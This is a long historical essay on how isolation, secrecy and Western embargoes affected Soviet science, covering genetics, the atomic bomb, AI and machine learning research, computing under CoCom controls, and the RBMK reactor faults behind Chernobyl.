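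The comparison suggests that ideology severely damaged genetics and economics, while mathematics, which suffered only from isolation, stayed strong but somewhat cut off. The comparison is imperfect because the three subjects also differ in what they need and in how much the Party cared about their conclusions. Isolation probably also made ideological control easier, because a Soviet geneticist who could have taken a job in Edinburgh, or invited foreign colleagues to judge Lysenko's results, would have been harder to silence.

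### The atomic bomb

The United States and Britain imposed isolation on the Soviet atomic bomb project by keeping their own work on the bomb secret. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded from this silence that the Americans were building a weapon, and wrote to Stalin.

Soviet spies supplied much of what scientific journals left out. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, who passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The US government also published a general account of its bomb project in August 1945. After the war in Europe ended, Soviet teams collected uranium and recruited scientists in Germany. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American design, on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test.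 Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two.

If that estimate is right, Soviet physicists would have built an atomic bomb by the early 1950s without the stolen drawings. They had been first-rate before the war, and Stalin gave them almost unlimited money and labor. Even with the drawings, the Soviet Union had to build a whole industry to enrich uranium and run reactors, and train the people to operate it.

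High-priority work also protected scientists from ideology. In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* describes how computer specialists paid lip service to the campaign in political education sessions, then returned to military work, including calculations for the hydrogen bomb.

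The Soviet atomic bomb is a good precedent for a country that wants to match something a rival has already built. It's a weaker one for frontier AI, where the best models improve every few months. A copy of the 1945 American design was still a formidable weapon in 1949, but a copy of a four-year-old AI model would be far behind.

### The official Soviet AI program

After Stalin's death, cybernetics became respectable, and according to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet*, scientific trends suppressed under Stalin began to re-emerge under its name. Soviet AI research grew out of this movement. The Academy of Sciences created its first council on AI in 1973, and in 1975 the field's main international conference met in Tbilisi, Soviet Georgia, with 220 foreign participants, over a hundred of them American. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023)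 also describes a two-week Soviet tour of American laboratories in 1977, as well as talks about a joint research center.

Cooperation faded at the end of the 1970s, after the invasion of Afghanistan and the repression of the human rights movement. The Soviet field remained small. Germogen Pospelov, who led the official program, estimated in 1986 that about 250 people worked on AI in the Soviet Union, while the United States probably had several thousand. He linked the field's weakness to the growing Soviet lag in computers and software.

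The program's members also had their own idea of AI. They mostly rejected the comparison between minds and computers because they saw human thought as social and creative. In a 1961 story by the engineer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 people in a stadium pass ones and zeros to each other and unknowingly translate a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Dneprov's point was much the same as that of the American philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980. Official researchers concentrated on software to help manage complicated organizations, and ultimately the planned economy.

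This definition left out much of the Soviet work we now associate with AI. The chess program Kaissa, which Mikhail Donskoy's group developed at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, won the first World Computer Chess Championship in Stockholm in 1974. Pospelov's colleagues classed it as operations research because it searched through combinations of moves and did not imitate a human player. They preferred the approach of the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik, who tried to model how a master thinks but never produced a competitive program.

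Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked at the same institute as Donskoy, did not belong to any of the official AI bodies or take part in the AI congresses that the Soviet Union hosted in the 1970s. Closed borders had little to do with this, since many Western AI researchers of the time also regarded statistical learning as a separate subject.

### Soviet ideas in modern machine learning

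Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when a rule that fits its training examples will also work on new ones. Their answer depends on how flexible the available rules are. They measured flexibility by the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way, a number now called the VC dimension. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can do this for three points that are not in a row, but never for four, so their VC dimension is three. For rules with VC dimension h and n training examples, the error on new data will, with high probability, exceed the error on the training data by no more than roughly

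√(h / n)

if we ignore constants and logarithmic terms. Four times as many examples therefore cut the possible gap in half. For today's largest neural networks h is so big that the formula promises almost nothing, but it was the first general answer to the question. Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced it in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971, and an English translation followed the same year.

Alexey Ivakhnenko began training multilayer networks in Kyiv in the mid-1960s. His method built a network one layer at a time, tested each unit on data not used for training and discarded those that did badly. In 1971 he described an eight-layer network in an American engineering journal. The method found some users in forecasting and engineering, but the Western researchers who later developed deep learning mostly did not build on it. Neural networks were then out of fashion in the West, and few people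 were looking for a way to train deep ones. Censorship can't explain the limited uptake, since the paper was in English.

Soviet mathematicians also studied how fast a computer can find the best solution to a problem. Neural networks learn by a version of gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error. For smooth problems with a single valley, the error of plain gradient descent after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin showed that no method that relies only on gradients can do better than 1/k² in general. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a method that reaches this limit, and standard software for training neural networks now includes a variant of it. Yudin led a laboratory in Moscow that INFORMS's *Soviet Institutions* lists among the main Soviet centers of optimization research, and Boldyrev notes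 that he worked at a classified military institute.

Machine learning researchers adopted Nesterov's method widely only in the 2000s and 2010s, long after the Soviet Union ended. The delay was probably due more to low demand than to isolation, because simple gradient methods became attractive once datasets were too large for more elaborate ones.

Western mathematicians could move quickly when a Soviet result solved a problem they cared about. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan announced, without proofs, that an algorithm could solve Kantorovich's linear programming problems in a time that grows only moderately with their size. Two Hungarian mathematicians, Péter Gács and László Lovász, supplied the proofs, reportedly in a couple of days (INFORMS, 2026), and about 300 people heard the results at a conference in Montreal that August. Khachiyan published his full version early the next year.

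Western theorists learned of Vapnik's work on the VC dimension from publications, and a 1989 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues made it central to the American theory of machine learning. But the theory had little effect on people who built working systems until Vapnik moved to the United States at the end of 1990 and joined Bell Labs. In 1992 he, Bernhard Boser and Isabelle Guyon presented the method that became known as the support vector machine, which separates two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. Vapnik had worked on a simpler version in Moscow in the 1960s. The technique that let the new method draw curved boundaries came from a 1964 paper by Mark Aizerman's group, Vapnik's competitors at the same Moscow institute. A 1995 paper by Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended the method to data that no boundary separates perfectly. Support vector machines were among the most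 popular tools in machine learning until deep neural networks overtook them after 2012.

Both main ideas had therefore been in one Moscow building for nearly 30 years. Bell Labs added faster computers, large collections of handwritten digits to test on and colleagues who wanted a system that worked. Computers were improving everywhere in the 1990s, so somebody else might have combined the same ideas before long. But Vapnik's theory had been available in English since 1971, and engineers took it up only after he came to work with them.

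## How much of the Soviet lag in computing did Western embargoes cause?

The Western allies' embargo on technology was more likely to damage Soviet computing than Soviet mathematics, because mathematicians could do first-rate work with paper and a few good colleagues, while computer builders also needed parts, factories and customers. But the Soviet computer industry also had serious problems of its own making, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of the embargo.

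### A strong start and a slow decline

Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv began work on the Soviet Union's first stored-program computer, the MESM, in 1948. It was running in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC, the first machine of this type. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to manufacture a computer in series.

The gap opened over the next fifteen years, most of all in the number of machines. American companies found that businesses would pay for computers to keep their records. Soviet engineers still thought of computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, and for that they often preferred analog machines, which represent quantities by voltages instead of digits and were simpler to build. By 1961 they had designed almost two dozen digital models, but Soviet factories had made only a few hundred machines. The most important model, the M-20, ran on vacuum tubes, and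 its transistor version did not appear until late 1964. Goodman estimates that the Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 of the two versions over about 15 years. IBM built more than 14,000 of a single series of transistor computers between 1960 and 1963.

The BESM-6 was the best Soviet machine of the period. Until 1973 its central processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production, but it was much slower than the American CDC 6600, which came out a year or two earlier. Slow memory and unreliable storage and printing devices kept users from fully using the processor, and the factory made only a little over 150 machines in 12 years.

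Programs were even scarcer than machines. Until the early 1970s most Soviet programmers wrote in machine language, the numeric code built into each computer, because the software that translates more readable languages took up too much memory. Users also had to repair their own computers, and over time their modifications made some machines so different that institutes with the same model could not share programs.

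### Copying IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same programs, so a customer could move from a small model to a large one without rewriting its software. The Soviet Union tried to build a compatible family, the Ural-10 series, but it was poorly suited to record-keeping, and its factory probably made no more than 1,000 machines. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 computers by 1970.

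Moscow announced a new family of computers, the Unified System or Ryad ("series"), in December 1967, and soon pressed its East European allies to join. Some partners wanted an original design out of national pride. The East Germans, who were already copying IBM, argued for copying the System/360. They prevailed, partly because IBM and its customers had written a vast number of programs that the partners could borrow.

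Ryad engineers designed their own circuits rather than copying IBM's, but made them execute the same instructions so that IBM's programs would run on them. Compatibility was uneven. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes an East German model that ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, and a Soviet model on which Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program.

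According to Time magazine, the Soviet project to copy IBM's System/360 began when KGB agents "evidently" took one of the computers from West Germany in the late 1960s. But theft was probably not decisive. CIA analysts concluded that IBM's technical documents, many of them openly available, helped the designers more than the machines did. Several East European countries had also bought smaller System/360 computers legally, and their specialists could join SHARE, the main IBM users' group. Goodman thought there was no effective way to keep the System/360 software or its manuals from the Soviet bloc.

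The copies still arrived late. The first prototypes appeared in 1971, but the Minsk factory took its model back for redesign within two months of starting production. The largest of the original models reached production only in 1977. In 1973 customers could order only about half of the promised peripherals, such as disk drives and printers, and most of these were comparable to what IBM had sold in the mid-1960s. Planners had hoped to have 35,000 Ryads running by 1980, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). Goodman estimated that several thousand were in operation in 1979.

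Soviet users still gained a lot from Ryad. Older card readers had jammed so often that some were out of action half the time. With Ryad, disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters became generally available for the first time.

The dates in Goodman's history and the CIA analysts' study allow a rough measure of the lag:

| Step | Western machine | Soviet-bloc machine | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
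| Stored-program computer | EDSAC, 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 years |
| Large transistor computer | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, 1964 | 6 years |
| Medium-sized computer with integrated circuits | RCA Spectra 70/45, 1965 | First successful models, 1972–73 | 7 to 8 years |
| IBM System/370 or its copy | IBM, 1970–71 | Ryad II, about 1979 | 8 to 9 years |

Most of the lag had built up by the mid-1960s, and it grew slowly after that. The dates used to measure the lag understate it, because they record when a machine first went into production, not how many customers had one that worked. CIA analysts expected that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would still be using computers comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, a lag of about 15 years.

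### How CoCom worked

CoCom operated throughout these years without a treaty. *The Nature of the Problem*, part of a 1987 report by the US National Academies, describes it as an informal body whose members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. The members agreed on lists of goods to control, and each government then licensed its own companies' exports. A government could decide alone on less sensitive items but needed the committee's approval for more sensitive ones.

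The lists covered nuclear reactors, guided missile systems, computers, microelectronics and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The members revised them every few years, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Some early entries, such as typewriters, made little strategic sense. According to the panel, withholding technology was meant to make it harder for the Soviet Union to improve its weapons and to force it to spend its own money on research, including the dead ends that a buyer of finished technology can skip.

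Among CoCom's members, only the United States controlled re-exports, so a Belgian company needed American permission to resell an American computer to Austria. Most other members thought this violated their sovereignty and would not help enforce it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* reports that about 90 percent of re-export applications, by value, came from companies based in the United States or their affiliates. Independent foreign firms apparently either did not know the rule or ignored it.

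American officials also spread their effort thinly. The panel estimated that individual or bulk licenses covered about half of the nonmilitary manufactured goods the United States exported in 1985. In a sample of individual license applications, two-thirds were for goods that any member could ship to China without asking the committee. One American customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

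### Smugglers, spies and rival buyers

Much of what is known about Soviet purchasing comes from a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, who passed documents to French intelligence in 1981. The documents showed that the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, collected requests from the defense ministries and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reproduces some of these requests, including one for the KGB to obtain documents on three models of the IBM 370. The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for such purchases. The CIA's *The Farewell Dossier* adds that détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s, gave Soviet collectors new opportunities.

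Smugglers usually used companies that existed mainly on paper to buy computers legally in the West and then move them east, according to Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions*. Between 1977 and 1980 the West German businessman Werner Bruchhausen used companies in California to get American chipmaking equipment to the Soviet Union. Another West German, Richard Mueller, at one point had more than 75 firms. In 1983 his companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large VAX computers, which engineers could use to design chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some equipment got through, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*.

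The companies in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case, which led to American sanctions, used false paperwork instead of shipping through third countries. Norway's trade ministry recorded the controls as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's recorded the machine tools as an older model that CoCom did not restrict. *Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) explains that the tools could cut complex shapes along nine axes, which let Soviet factories mass-produce quiet propellers. The suppliers also updated and tuned the software at the Soviet plant, expert help that buyers did not get with computers that arrived through a chain of shell companies.

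Soviet buyers also hindered one another. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer, and that rival organizations often outbid one another. Ministries also sent identical requests through several intelligence agencies. Pentagon analysts identified two separate Soviet programs, one for acquiring single samples to copy and one for acquiring production equipment in bulk, which sometimes sought the same products for the same ministries.

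An IBM document from the 1970s, which the Computer History Museum (2020) has put online, lists only three large IBM systems in the Soviet Union, at Intourist, the Kama River truck factory and the Ministry of Chemistry. It names the Soviet plan as one obstacle to further sales, because the plan's goals were already fixed for the next four years and were very hard to change. Soviet planning could therefore prevent a Western sale even when CoCom's export controls did not.

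### What the embargo achieved

The embargo made Western technology slower and more expensive to get. Intelligence sources estimated that Soviet buyers paid at least twice the market price for smuggled dual-use goods. In the early 1980s, Soviet agents met only about a third of requests each year, so most ministries had to wait. Ordinary company security and counterintelligence, rather than export controls, caused some of that failure.

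Seventy percent of the Western items the Soviet Union obtained in the late 1970s were subject to controls, and the share was the same in the early 1980s, after enforcement had tightened. Stricter enforcement could still have reduced Soviet purchases, because the figure covers only the items obtained and would stay the same if controlled and uncontrolled purchases had fallen in equal proportion.

By 1987, only one major study had tried to estimate the value of the controls in dollars. For this 1985 report, sponsored by the Pentagon, experts reviewed about 2,000 export license applications, most of which the United States had rejected in 1983 and 1984. They identified 79 that involved important technology with good prospects for copying, and estimated that approving these sales would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years, and that NATO would have had to spend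 $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to counter the improved Soviet weapons.

The Academies' panel doubted these figures because the experts had not checked whether the Soviet Union could buy the same goods elsewhere or use them, and had assumed that a rejected application meant the buyer never got the item. The Pentagon also did not give the panel the underlying data it requested. The estimate is roughly consistent with one other number, however. Soviet ministries calculated that only part of the Western technology they acquired saved them 400 million rubles, or about $640 million, in 1980 alone. The rejected sales would have been worth $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year, so they were plausibly worth about as much as the technology that got through. But both figures concern military research in general, and neither can be converted into years of lag in computing.

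The best-known estimate put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology. The Academies' panel gave this figure in 1987, and its successor repeated it in 1991 as a minimum. The figure measures the size of the gap but not how much of it the embargo caused. The 1987 panel, which supported controls, thought even an influx of Western technology was unlikely to close much of the gap as long as the West kept innovating quickly.

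The Pentagon, which was more alarmed, claimed in 1985 that the Soviet Union had used enormous resources to narrow the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, particularly microelectronics, and that almost every Soviet military research project benefited from Western documents and equipment. Soviet factories had indeed copied the Intel 8080A microprocessor so closely that they even imitated its part number. But Pentagon analysts warned that copying would get harder as chips grew to hundreds of thousands of connections.

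Soviet industry never achieved reliable mass production of chips with features finer than 1.5 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) or with more than about 30,000 transistors each, according to a 1994 paper in *High-Performance Computing* by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, three of them Russian specialists. Intel's 8086 had roughly that many transistors in 1978. By the early 1990s Western manufacturers were putting more than a million on a chip.

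The embargo probably hurt Soviet chipmaking most. The Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, many of them illegally, yet it could not keep up. Even American companies that opened chip plants abroad, with full access to the process and the equipment, took a long time to reproduce their own products. Soviet factories had to work without the sellers' engineers because the embargo kept them away, though secretive Soviet officials would hardly have welcomed them anyway.

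Soviet designers made up part of the shortfall by concentrating on parallel computers, which split a calculation among many slow processors, and users put great effort into algorithms that got more out of weak machines. The Russian authors considered these efforts very successful for high-priority work. One of them, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at the nuclear weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, so he knew that work well but was also judging his own side's achievements. Western specialists had seen little of this work in print. Ordinary users did not get these benefits, and even the weapons designers' algorithms could not make up for poor storage devices.

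### Causes at home

In the early 1970s most of the Soviet bloc faced the same CoCom rules, but some members did better in computing than others. Goodman thought some East European countries might be ahead of the Soviet Union relative to their size, and that one of the main reasons was their greater contact with Western specialists. The computer industries of East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia were in some ways more sophisticated than the Soviet one, and the Ryad computers depended on their peripherals and software. If the embargo had been the main cause of the Soviet lag, we would expect these countries to have lagged as much.

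The comparison is imperfect because East Germany had inherited an office-machine industry, and Washington sometimes licensed exports to Poland and Romania more generously than to Moscow. But it fits Goodman's evidence that Soviet travel bans kept technology out. Other political restrictions stopped much of what Soviet specialists did learn from spreading at home. Galeev and Sastry credit two American engineers who worked in the Soviet Union, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, with making rare breakthroughs possible there, but few others followed them.

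Low military demand also held computing back, especially before the late 1960s. The armed forces could have demanded a huge effort to catch up, as Stalin had for the atomic bomb. They knew how the American military was using computers, and Goodman concludes that they chose not to press for more. He thinks they could have had better transistor machines before 1964 with an investment well within their means. Western firms learned transistor technology quickly, so the delay is hard to blame on a lack of published information. But much Soviet military computing was secret, and Goodman admits that outsiders knew little about how well it worked.

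Planning targets did lasting damage to the computers the Soviet Union built. Because planners counted processors above all, factory managers put peripherals second and repairs last. Managers also avoided exceeding their targets by much, since the higher output could become the next year's quota. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. At an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, an expensive Ryad computer stood for three years in a room without air conditioning and regularly overheated. The institute's machines worked three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen. Some managers also avoided computers because they would have kept a record of the unofficial deals that got the managers their supplies.

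By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was making more computers than it could properly support, so extra imports would have helped much less than in a country that used its machines well. This weakens the case that the embargo caused the lag in using computers, but not the case that it caused part of the lag in making them.

Even the Pentagon mostly blamed the Soviet system. Its 1985 paper, which argued for tighter controls, attributed the continuing need for Western technology to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and insularity from the West. According to the 1994 paper, the two main obstacles to Soviet high-performance computing were cumbersome political and economic structures and a technology base that could not support world-class machines. The paper also said that security policies on both sides had forced the industry to develop largely on its own.

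### Did copying make the lag permanent?

Copying IBM gave the Soviet bloc proven designs and a wealth of software, but its designers had to wait until a Western system had succeeded before they could start on their own version. Ryad, their copy of the System/360, then took about as long to develop as the original, so IBM had introduced the System/370 before the first Ryad machines reached customers. A country that copies this way stays at least one product generation behind unless it develops machines faster than the leader.

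The 1987 panel suspected that dependence on older Western equipment might have maintained or even widened the Soviet lag. Goodman was less critical of the choice to rely on Western designs, because Soviet industry had done poorly with its own in the 1960s and Ryad was clearly better than the machines it replaced.

Japanese companies also built IBM-compatible machines and were the most successful imitators. They used compatibility to win customers from IBM, which gave them a strong reason to make better and cheaper machines. Japan was also a CoCom member, so its companies could buy American components and deal with American engineers. Japan's success shows that copying need not leave a country behind, but we can't tell from it whether lack of competition or lack of access held the Soviet copiers back.

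### Why the share can't be calculated

The Soviet Union would almost certainly have trailed American computer manufacturers even without CoCom. Britain held a strong second place in computing around 1950 and never faced an embargo, yet it fell far behind the United States by the mid-1960s, as did the rest of Western Europe. The main difference is that a British bank could buy an IBM machine, while a Soviet bank generally could not. Free trade would have helped Soviet computer users more than Soviet computer makers, some of whom might have lost their customers to IBM.

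Nobody knows how much computer trade with the West Moscow would have allowed without the embargoes. Its planners were short of foreign currency, and its leaders wanted an independent industry in a strategic technology. They might have bought thousands of Western machines, as they bought other Western equipment, or bought a few hundred and kept the foreign technicians out.

The causes also worked together, so the lag can't be split into percentages by cause. Suppose a Soviet engineer in 1975 had no decent disk drive because Western rules restricted the sale of good ones and Soviet factories had little reason to make them. If lifting either obstacle would have produced a drive, each one accounts for the whole shortage. If both had to go, lifting the embargo alone would have changed nothing. The record contains examples of both cases, but no one has counted them.

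The best test of the embargo's effect would have been to end it suddenly while the planned economy was still in place. Something close to this happened in the 1970s, when détente loosened the controls and the Soviet Union imported more technology than ever, but the lag did not shrink. However, some controls remained throughout those years. CoCom freed most personal computers for export only in 1990, when the Soviet economy was already falling apart, and it closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

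## Did secrecy make Soviet nuclear technology less safe?

Soviet computing lagged for too many reasons to isolate the effect of any one of them. The effects of closed institutions are easier to see in nuclear safety, because investigators later pieced together what Soviet engineers knew about the dangers of the RBMK reactor, when they learned it and whom they told. An RBMK exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the explosion and fires released at least 5 percent of the radioactive core. Two workers died that night, and another 28 people died of radiation sickness within weeks.

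The best account of the causes is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It revises the group's 1986 conclusions and reprints a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg.

### Two faults in the reactor

A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms once something has slowed them down. In the RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, while water flowing through the core carried away the heat and absorbed some neutrons. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so more atoms split, the power rose and more water boiled. In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens when the water boils away.

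Engineers measure the state of a chain reaction by its reactivity:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Here k is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. At ρ = 0 the power is steady, and above zero it grows. A fraction β of the neutrons, well under 1 percent, emerges seconds late, which slows the growth enough for people and machines to control it. Once ρ exceeds β, the power can multiply in less than a second.

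The RBMK's designers calculated that if the core lost all its cooling water, reactivity would rise to 2β, where β is the fraction of fission neutrons that are delayed, and then fall below zero, so the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onward showed reactivity rising to about 5β with no shutdown. The danger grew as the fuel aged. At the first RBMK, near Leningrad, the measured effect of steam on reactivity was −0.22β when the core held 211 extra neutron absorbers and +5.1β when only 32 remained. Operators removed the absorbers to get more energy out of the fuel, as the designers had intended.

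The second fault was in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to absorb neutrons and reduce power. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below it. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water underneath. If the rod then came down, the graphite pushed out that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core briefly went up. Full insertion took 18 seconds. With only about seven rods' worth of absorption left in the core, the emergency shutdown would have added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

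The faults made each other worse. Pulling out the rods strengthened the steam effect and left the rods where a shutdown would speed up the reaction.

### What Soviet engineers knew

Soviet officials concealed nuclear accidents long before the first RBMK reactor. On September 29, 1957, radioactive waste exploded at a storage site near the Mayak plant in the Urals, an accident now named after the nearby town of Kyshtym. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) describes how the biologist Zhores Medvedev, in exile in Britain, worked out roughly what had happened from Soviet ecological research on contaminated lakes and streams. The censors had let the ecologists publish their measurements but not the cause of the contamination.

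The first serious warning about the RBMK itself came on the night of November 30, 1975, at the Leningrad plant. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the event mainly from memoirs. The shift was taking one of two turbines out of service when an engineer disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down. After a shutdown, xenon builds up in the reactor and absorbs neutrons, which makes a restart very difficult for a day or two. The crew did not want to lose electricity output or their bonus, so they broke the operating rules and pulled out almost all the control rods. Power returned only in the area around one fuel channel, which overheated and burst. Radioactive material escaped, and the people living nearby were not warned.

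The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons, while the Ministry of Power was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl. The weapons ministry investigated the accident alone and did not let the Ministry of Power's staff read the findings. Officially, the channel had burst because of a manufacturing defect. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer who was training at Leningrad, went to the control room the day after the accident but could not see the log, because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with the Ministry of Power. Within days the government approved two more RBMKs for Chernobyl.

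Some lessons reached the other plants. The designers added control rods and required operators to keep at least 15 rods' worth of absorption in the core. But operators were not told the reason for this minimum. According to the IAEA, they thought it was there to help them keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that going below it could make the reactor unstable.

In 1976 an official commission recommended work on a faster shutdown system, which nobody installed until after the Chernobyl accident. In 1980 the institute that had designed the RBMK listed conditions that made the reactor harder to control, including low power, few control rods in the core, a fast flow of cooling water and well-used fuel. Chernobyl's Unit 4 had all of these conditions on the night it exploded.

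Engineers measured the control rod fault in late 1983, while starting up new RBMK reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4. The chief designer's organization told all the RBMK plants that it would limit how many rods operators could pull out completely. It never did, and "apparently the matter was forgotten," the advisory group wrote. Many specialists believed the conditions that made the fault dangerous would never occur.

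### The accident and the first explanation

The Chernobyl crew were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the power had dropped to 30 and they could only get it back to 200, even after withdrawing nearly all the control rods. As the turbine slowed, the pumps delivered less water and more of it boiled. Then the emergency shutdown sent the rods back in. Nobody is certain what started the power surge, but the advisory group thought the rods probably played a decisive part.

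In August 1986 Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that operators had caused the Chernobyl accident through an extremely unlikely series of rule violations. They did not mention the control rod fault, although reports to the Soviet government's commission had identified several design defects by early June. One of the supposed violations, running the reactor below 700 megawatts, had not been against any rule.

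This explanation also suited Western nuclear spokesmen. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they endorsed the emphasis on human error while reassuring the public that no such accident could happen in their own countries.

Foreign analysts then tried to reproduce the accident on computers with the data from Vienna. Some could not get a large enough surge from the steam effect alone, so they proposed the control rods as another cause. Soviet experts confirmed this at a second Vienna conference in the autumn of 1987. Outsiders with sparse data had thus taken about a year to find a fault that the designers had known about since 1983. It helped that they knew the reactor had exploded, but their success is still a good indication that an outside review could have found the fault before the accident.

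### Secrecy, money or weak regulation?

Secrecy did not cause the faults in the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. Shteynberg's commission found that planners had compared three reactor types for the plant and chose the RBMK, which ranked worst on engineering and economics, because its equipment was easier to get. Wellerstein (2017), reviewing the historian Sonja Schmid's book on the Soviet nuclear industry before Chernobyl, adds that the RBMK could also be converted to make plutonium for weapons, and that planners left out a containment dome to save money.

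Secrecy also can't explain why the designers failed to correct faults they knew about. They announced the main remedies less than six weeks after the explosion, so they already knew roughly what to do. Engineers later cut the time for inserting the control rods from 18 seconds to 12 and added a separate system that acts within 2.5 seconds. A strong regulator could have forced them to make these changes earlier, but until 1984 the nuclear safety committee was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Managers also had to meet electricity targets.

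Some things were unknown even to the designers, who had no calculations of the steam effect below half power. The commission blamed this kind of gap partly on "chronically outdated" Soviet computing, and adequate three-dimensional models of the reactor appeared only shortly before the accident. The lag in computing therefore probably made reactors less safe too, and Western embargoes share a little of the responsibility to the extent that they caused the lag.

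Soviet officials also ignored lessons that were freely available. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and American investigators published their findings on operator training and confusing control rooms. The IAEA concluded that the Soviet Union had not acted on any of these findings.

The strongest case against secrecy concerns what the operators were not told. Schmid found that they carried enormous responsibility, but their superiors did not trust them with all the details of how the reactors worked, some of which were military secrets. Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further, saying that the authorities suppressed knowledge of the flaw and that the crew's ignorance led them to do exactly the wrong thing. On its website, the Chernobyl plant likewise accuses the designers of knowing about the faults and not telling the staff, though it has an obvious interest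 in that version. The Soviet government commission, which had the opposite interest, admitted serious design flaws but called the operators' mistakes the key cause in a text published by the National Security Archive.

Schmid thinks that operator error, reactor design and the Soviet system cannot individually explain the Chernobyl accident. In East European Film Bulletin's *Sonja Schmid on Chernobyl* (2016), she points out that operators everywhere constantly work around imperfect equipment. They have to know about the flaws to do that safely. The Chernobyl crew could not work around a fault in the shutdown system that nobody had explained to them.

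Secrecy therefore explains little about why the RBMK was dangerous in the first place, but a good deal about why it stayed dangerous after 1975. Yusov and colleagues think that an open inquiry into the Leningrad accident might have prevented Chernobyl. That seems plausible, but information was not enough in 1983. That year's warning reached the plants, but nothing changed because nobody with the power to insist on a fix took it seriously.

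### Accidents in open countries

The Three Mile Island accident also had a precursor that other operators did not learn from. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that had built the reactor warned colleagues in writing that this could have damaged the core. The company had still not passed the warning on to its customers eighteen months later, when the same kind of valve stuck at Three Mile Island and the operators made the same mistake. The delay happened because busy staff at a large company had not settled who should send the letter, not because of censorship.

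Democracies have also deliberately withheld information about nuclear accidents. Less than two weeks after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale in northwest England. The public heard about the fire within days, and the government banned the sale of milk from nearby farms. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, partly because he feared it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. The report remained secret until 1988.

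Japan had a free press and a commercial nuclear industry when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 meters could strike the site, but it did not build new defenses and gave the regulator the figure only days before the disaster. Schmid sees the same pattern as after Chernobyl, with people blaming the operators first and the design and the regulator later, though this time critics said the operators had followed the rules too strictly.

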